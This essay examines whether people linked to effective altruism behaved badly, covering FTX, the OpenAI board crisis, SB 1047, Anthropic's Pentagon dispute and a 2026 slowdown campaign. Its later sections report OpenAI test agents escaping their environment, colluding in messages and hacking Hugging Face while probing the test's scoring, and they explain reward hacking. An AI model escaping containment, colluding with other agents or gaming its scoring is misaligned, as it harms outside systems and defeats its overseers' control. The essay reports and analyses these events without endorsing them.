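MacAskill gave a different explanation in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). He had feared that the trial would turn up a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud, but it didn't. He argues that the fraud was a terrible bet even for a utilitarian, and cites research by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who found that white-collar criminals rarely calculate and often don't see their actions as fraud. MacAskill does worry about indirect effects. He says someone who gives away a fortune may feel entitled to break a few rules, and someone who admires big gambles may stop considering the downside.

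The fraud was a bad bet, but he may have thought it was a good one because he underestimated the chance of exposure. But he later admitted that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, which suggests vanity or greed. The fraud probably happened because his ethics had weakened his scruples and because he was successful and unsupervised.

The movement's leaders had reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried well before FTX collapsed. In April 2018 four Alameda executives told him to resign. In a planning document that TIME obtained, they accused him of "misreporting numbers" and wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. His co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. According to one email, MacAskill dismissed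 the worries as "rumor". In 2022, when Elon Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" That year the fund gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

None of the people who gave these warnings foresaw the fraud, which prosecutors say began in 2019. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he hadn't taken sides in 2018. He said several people who had left Alameda later decided they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. One of them kept most of his life savings on FTX. Leading venture capital firms had also invested in it. One former employee recalled that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. MacAskill says he remembers a tense conversation about something else, and that the other person doesn't think he meant to intimidate them.

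Nearly everyone at Alameda in its early days was an effective altruist, so membership in the movement can't explain why some people quit over Bankman-Fried's dishonesty and others stayed. The movement's leaders also made a familiar mistake, since universities and museums have often overlooked a rich donor's character. But effective altruists tell others to follow the evidence, and their leaders did no better than those institutions when the evidence was about their own donor.

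Afterwards Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the total it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that it tightened its checks on donors and decided to split its projects into independent organisations. It had also hired the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. Mintz's full report remains unpublished, and this finding does not rule out that people at Effective Ventures ignored signs of bad character.

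The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve conflicts of interest. But *We need an independent investigation*, a post on the movement's forum, quotes a statement by Kagan, a former trustee, that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then shown no interest in reforms or investigations. The reforms make it less likely that one donor could damage the whole movement again, but they don't show whether its leaders would now listen to a warning like Mac Aulay's.

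### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, four directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. VentureBeat noted that the three directors who didn't work for the company all had connections to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain. Adam D'Angelo had a weaker connection, through his seat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. The fourth director, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and was not known as an effective altruist.

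Testimony in Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI gives little support to many people's conclusion that believers in an AI apocalypse had staged a coup. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Toner testified that Sutskever approached her first and that a "pattern of behavior" led to Altman's dismissal, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) live blog from the trial. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). So the complaint about honesty began with two senior executives from outside the movement.

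McCauley similarly testified that the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also worried that the board couldn't properly oversee the company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, so fear of AI was at least a background factor. All of these witnesses had an interest in how people remember the dismissal. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board.

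The law firm WilmerHale had already reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. In March 2024 the company announced the firm's conclusions but kept the full report private. WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It thought the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct hadn't required them to remove him.

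The best evidence for an ideological motive is Toner's reply when executives warned that the company might collapse. She said its destruction could be consistent with its mission, *The New York Times* reported. OpenAI's charter put its duty to humanity ahead of its investors, so the remark is less fanatical than it sounds. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a nonprofit board may fire a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission.

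The directors handled the politics badly. They gave staff almost no explanation, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors could have explained themselves without changing their ethics. Most of what happened came from an ordinary dispute about whether a board could trust its chief executive.

### Paul Christiano at NIST

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. They feared his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how many people objected or how much the rushed hiring process bothered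 them. Members of Congress were already uneasy about a possible partnership between NIST and RAND.

Christiano was well qualified. He had helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback that made chatbots usable, and he had founded the Alignment Research Center. He had also said publicly that there might be a 50 percent chance of doom soon after AI reached human level. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed him head of AI safety in April, and no public wave of resignations followed.

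Christiano's professional ties would have given his critics a stronger argument than his opinion about doom did. He had served on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, which he left to take the job, and the institute tested an Anthropic model later that year. His opinion about doom gave other scientists a reason to check his methods, and outsiders could do so because the institute and its British counterpart jointly published their results on that model. The staff objected before he had done any work there, so the episode is evidence about his reputation rather than his conduct.

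### California's SB 1047

The fight over California's SB 1047 shows how EA-linked people behave as lobbyists. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and they could have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and a disaster followed. The bill's three sponsors were a youth group, an economic justice group, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy.

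Critics said Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had a conflict of interest because he had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools and might have gained customers from the bill. He said he would give up his shares.

The bill's supporters included Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. If EA-linked companies and campaigners had been following one plan, Anthropic would presumably have backed the stronger version.

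Some opponents claimed that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse a model, which was one of the clearest falsehoods in the debate. The provision they meant would have punished people who knowingly lied to the state about their safety plans. Large majorities in the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The EA-linked side accepted its defeat and tried again, and a year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Money, coalitions and compromise explain these events with little reference to moral philosophy.

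### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth blamed the company's effective altruism, which he has since called "defective altruism".

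The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin sides with Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Judges refuse to block the second designation while they consider it |
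| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin strikes down the first designation |
| 25 September | Washington | Judges uphold the second designation by 2 to 1 |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security didn't entitle it to "punish and retaliate against government critics", and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with a company it called a potential saboteur (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The majority in Washington saw a contract dispute, not retaliation, because the Pentagon had dealt with Anthropic for years while the company campaigned for AI safety.

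The rulings also differ because they apply different laws. The first law covers an "adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system, while the second covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did so, whatever its motive, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

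Moral conviction probably explains Anthropic's refusal, but few of the convictions are unique to effective altruists. A ban on surveillance is a side constraint of the kind critics say consequentialists lack. Someone who only maximised expected value might have given way to keep her influence over how the military uses AI. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Catholic theologians and Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, have urged the court to rehear the case. The theologians argue that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching.

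When Anthropic stood by its principle in February, nobody there could have known how investors would react, and the ban also forced defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work. The $200 million could look small in hindsight, at about 0.02 percent of the company's value, which the majority observed had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion.

The government had a legitimate worry about control, because a general can't plan around a weapon whose supplier may later restrict its use. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The judges in the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic can train its restrictions into the model. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government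 can stop buying a product it doesn't trust, which would have met the worry without labelling the company a threat to national security.

### The pledge to pause

In the same week as the Pentagon's announcement, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It had made the promise under a policy first published in 2023, and a new version of that policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

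Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause is the best example for critics who say that effective altruists treat promises as provisional. The argument for the change is about results. If Anthropic pauses while less careful companies carry on, it loses customers and influence, and the world may be no safer. But that is when outsiders most needed the pledge. A promise to pause only when pausing would do the company little harm gives little protection. Some people may also have taken jobs at Anthropic, or trusted it to regulate itself, because of the original pledge.

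Anthropic also had a financial motive for the change, since a pause would have cost it a great deal of money. OpenAI, whose leaders are not known as effective altruists, had added a similar exception to its own policy in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Two companies with different moral reputations therefore loosened their rules under the same competitive pressure. Anthropic announced its change publicly, so this was not a case of acting on secret moral views.

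### The slowdown campaign

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced bills, 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Coxon had resigned, and Amodei had called for slower development. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, claims that effective altruists arranged all this in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown.

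| Step | Link that The Stanford Review offers | What the link supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bills from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, 23 July | Anthropic is among both men's largest sources of donations | Possible access to both offices |
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Leaders or funders of the two groups that helped to organise it have EA ties | Strong ties among the organisers, none shown for most signatories |
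| Investigation of the hack by METR and Redwood Research, 26 August | The founders and investigators come from the movement | Strong ties, though OpenAI published its own report the same day |
| Coxon's resignation, September | *The Wall Street Journal* ran his interview 18 minutes before he posted | A planned media launch |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | It followed the other steps, and rival chief executives quickly endorsed it | No EA tie for Altman or Musk |

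Some of the links are mistaken or weak. The newspaper says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Encode AI, one of the letter's organisers. Tallinn is one of the institute's five founders and has sat on its board, but two other founders, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have run it. The newspaper ties Steven Adler, who helps to lead the other organiser, to effective altruism through an institute founded by Jason Crawford. Crawford is best known for championing technological progress, so he is an unlikely supporter of a slowdown. The newspaper doesn't mention that Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI, which is a more obvious reason for him to care about an accident there.

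It also reports that Redwood's founder once dated Ellison, which is irrelevant to the hack. It exaggerates a serious incident by saying that more than 1,200 agents "colluded to escape". The METR investigation found that about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

Other links are well supported. Page Hedley, Adler's colleague, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy. The METR and Redwood investigators are as close to the movement as the newspaper says. The strongest evidence is about Coxon. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Encode's general counsel and two other people reposted his thread within 15 minutes. Somebody surely told allies and reporters in advance. People who resign in protest often do that, and it doesn't make what Coxon said false.

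In a field this small, an investigator will find ties whether or not anyone is conspiring. The newspaper looked at forum accounts, old jobs, donors, flatmates and romances. If each of these five kinds of tie independently applied to 30 percent of people in AI safety, 83 percent would have at least one. Evidence of a plan would have to be something like a message from June proposing the sequence of events, and the newspaper cites none. People in the network don't always act together either. Earlier in the year, a group connected to the one that Anthropic funds ran advertisements against Obernolte's co-author on an AI bill.

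Both Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the hack, so the movement did not make it up. *The Economist* notes in its Hindustan Times editorial that at the end of September OpenAI also scrapped plans to release a new model that had seemed too dangerous in testing. People well outside the movement also supported slowing down. Musk, who was suing OpenAI that spring, endorsed Amodei's essay, as did Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. More than 60 Trump loyalists had asked for government approval of powerful models, though the movement may have been involved in that letter. The polls described earlier show that much of the public was worried too.

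The chief executives may have had selfish reasons, because an agreed slowdown would let the leading companies spend less on racing one another while smaller competitors stayed behind. EA-linked campaigners had wanted such rules for years and used an accident to press for them, as environmental groups did after the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year, after a long deadlock. EA-linked people seem to have been at the centre of an organised political campaign. They should be open about that, but the newspaper hasn't shown that they deceived anyone about the danger.

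### Early warnings and the race

Some early warnings about AI were specific enough to check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Christiano and four others, described "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Several of the six had ties to the movement, but they wrote the 2016 paper at universities and companies, and other researchers had noticed the problem before.

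Daniel Kokotajlo, who also reposted Coxon, wrote a forecast in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He and his later co-authors say it anticipated AI models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. This is their own assessment, and failed forecasts are easy to forget. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, estimated in 2020 that AI would probably transform the world by about 2050, then moved her estimate to 2040 two years later. So even people known for expecting fast progress had once expected it to be slower.

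Kokotajlo's conduct is better evidence of his honesty than his forecasts are. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. After journalists reported on the company's non-disparagement agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and let him keep the shares. Greed and ordinary office politics don't explain his refusal very well.

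The most serious point against effective altruists' record is that they helped start the AI race they now want to slow. *The Economist* says they helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the danger should control the technology. But OpenAI's main founders in 2015 were Musk and Altman, neither an effective altruist. The movement contributed soon afterwards, when a grant from Open Philanthropy brought Karnofsky a seat on the board. It contributed more to Anthropic, since its donors supplied much of the early money.

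The founders' ethics explains much of their decision to start AI companies. If someone is going to build a dangerous technology anyway, a person who judges by results has a reason to build it first and more carefully. But every founder can believe this about herself. Suppose five groups each think they are the most careful, and each starts a company so that the others won't win. At least four of them are wrong, and the public has five companies racing instead of one. The founders' conclusion also made them extremely rich, which is a reason to doubt how hard they looked for flaws in it. Google and others would have developed powerful models without any of them, so the movement probably sped up the race but didn't cause it. Nobody can say by how much, or whether the safety research it funded makes up for the lost time.

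### What a fair comparison would need

Effective altruists should be compared with others who held similar jobs and faced similar temptations. For Bankman-Fried, that means other founders of cryptocurrency companies. Do Kwon of Terraform Labs was sentenced to 15 years for fraud and Alex Mashinsky of Celsius to 12, and neither was an effective altruist. Toner and McCauley should be compared with directors of other nonprofits who lost confidence in a chief executive, Anthropic with OpenAI, Google and Meta, and congressional fellows funded by Coefficient Giving with those funded by industry.

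Even if we compare the right groups, we can't use famous cases to establish how common misconduct is, because people remember those cases for having gone wrong. Suppose 400 EA-linked people and 4,000 others have held powerful posts in AI, and 2 percent of each group did something seriously dishonest. A critic could name eight scandals in the first group and a defender could name 80 in the second, even though the two groups were equally honest.

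The scandals that become public are also a biased sample. If 2 percent of people were dishonest both among 400 EA-linked people and among 4,000 others, there would be 8 cases in the first group and 80 in the second. If journalists looked harder at the EA-linked group and uncovered half of its cases, but only a quarter of the others, they would report 4 cases in 400 and 20 in 4,000. The EA-linked group would look twice as dishonest even though the true rates were the same. A study that found no misconduct among 50 EA-linked officials would also be weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

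The severity of misconduct matters as well as its frequency, since FTX did more harm than hundreds of small lies would have done. But FTX was one event, so counting the three effective altruists involved as three independent failures would overstate the evidence it provides about the rest of the movement.

To compare effective altruists' record with other people's, researchers would list everyone who held certain posts over a fixed period, such as directors of AI companies and advisers to congressional committees. They would decide in advance what counted as misconduct and who counted as EA-linked, then judge each case without knowing which group the person belonged to. Fixing the definition of EA-linked early matters because both critics and defenders are tempted to change it to suit the results. For example, a critic who counts Anthropic as part of the movement when it drops a pledge must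 also count it when it gives up a contract.
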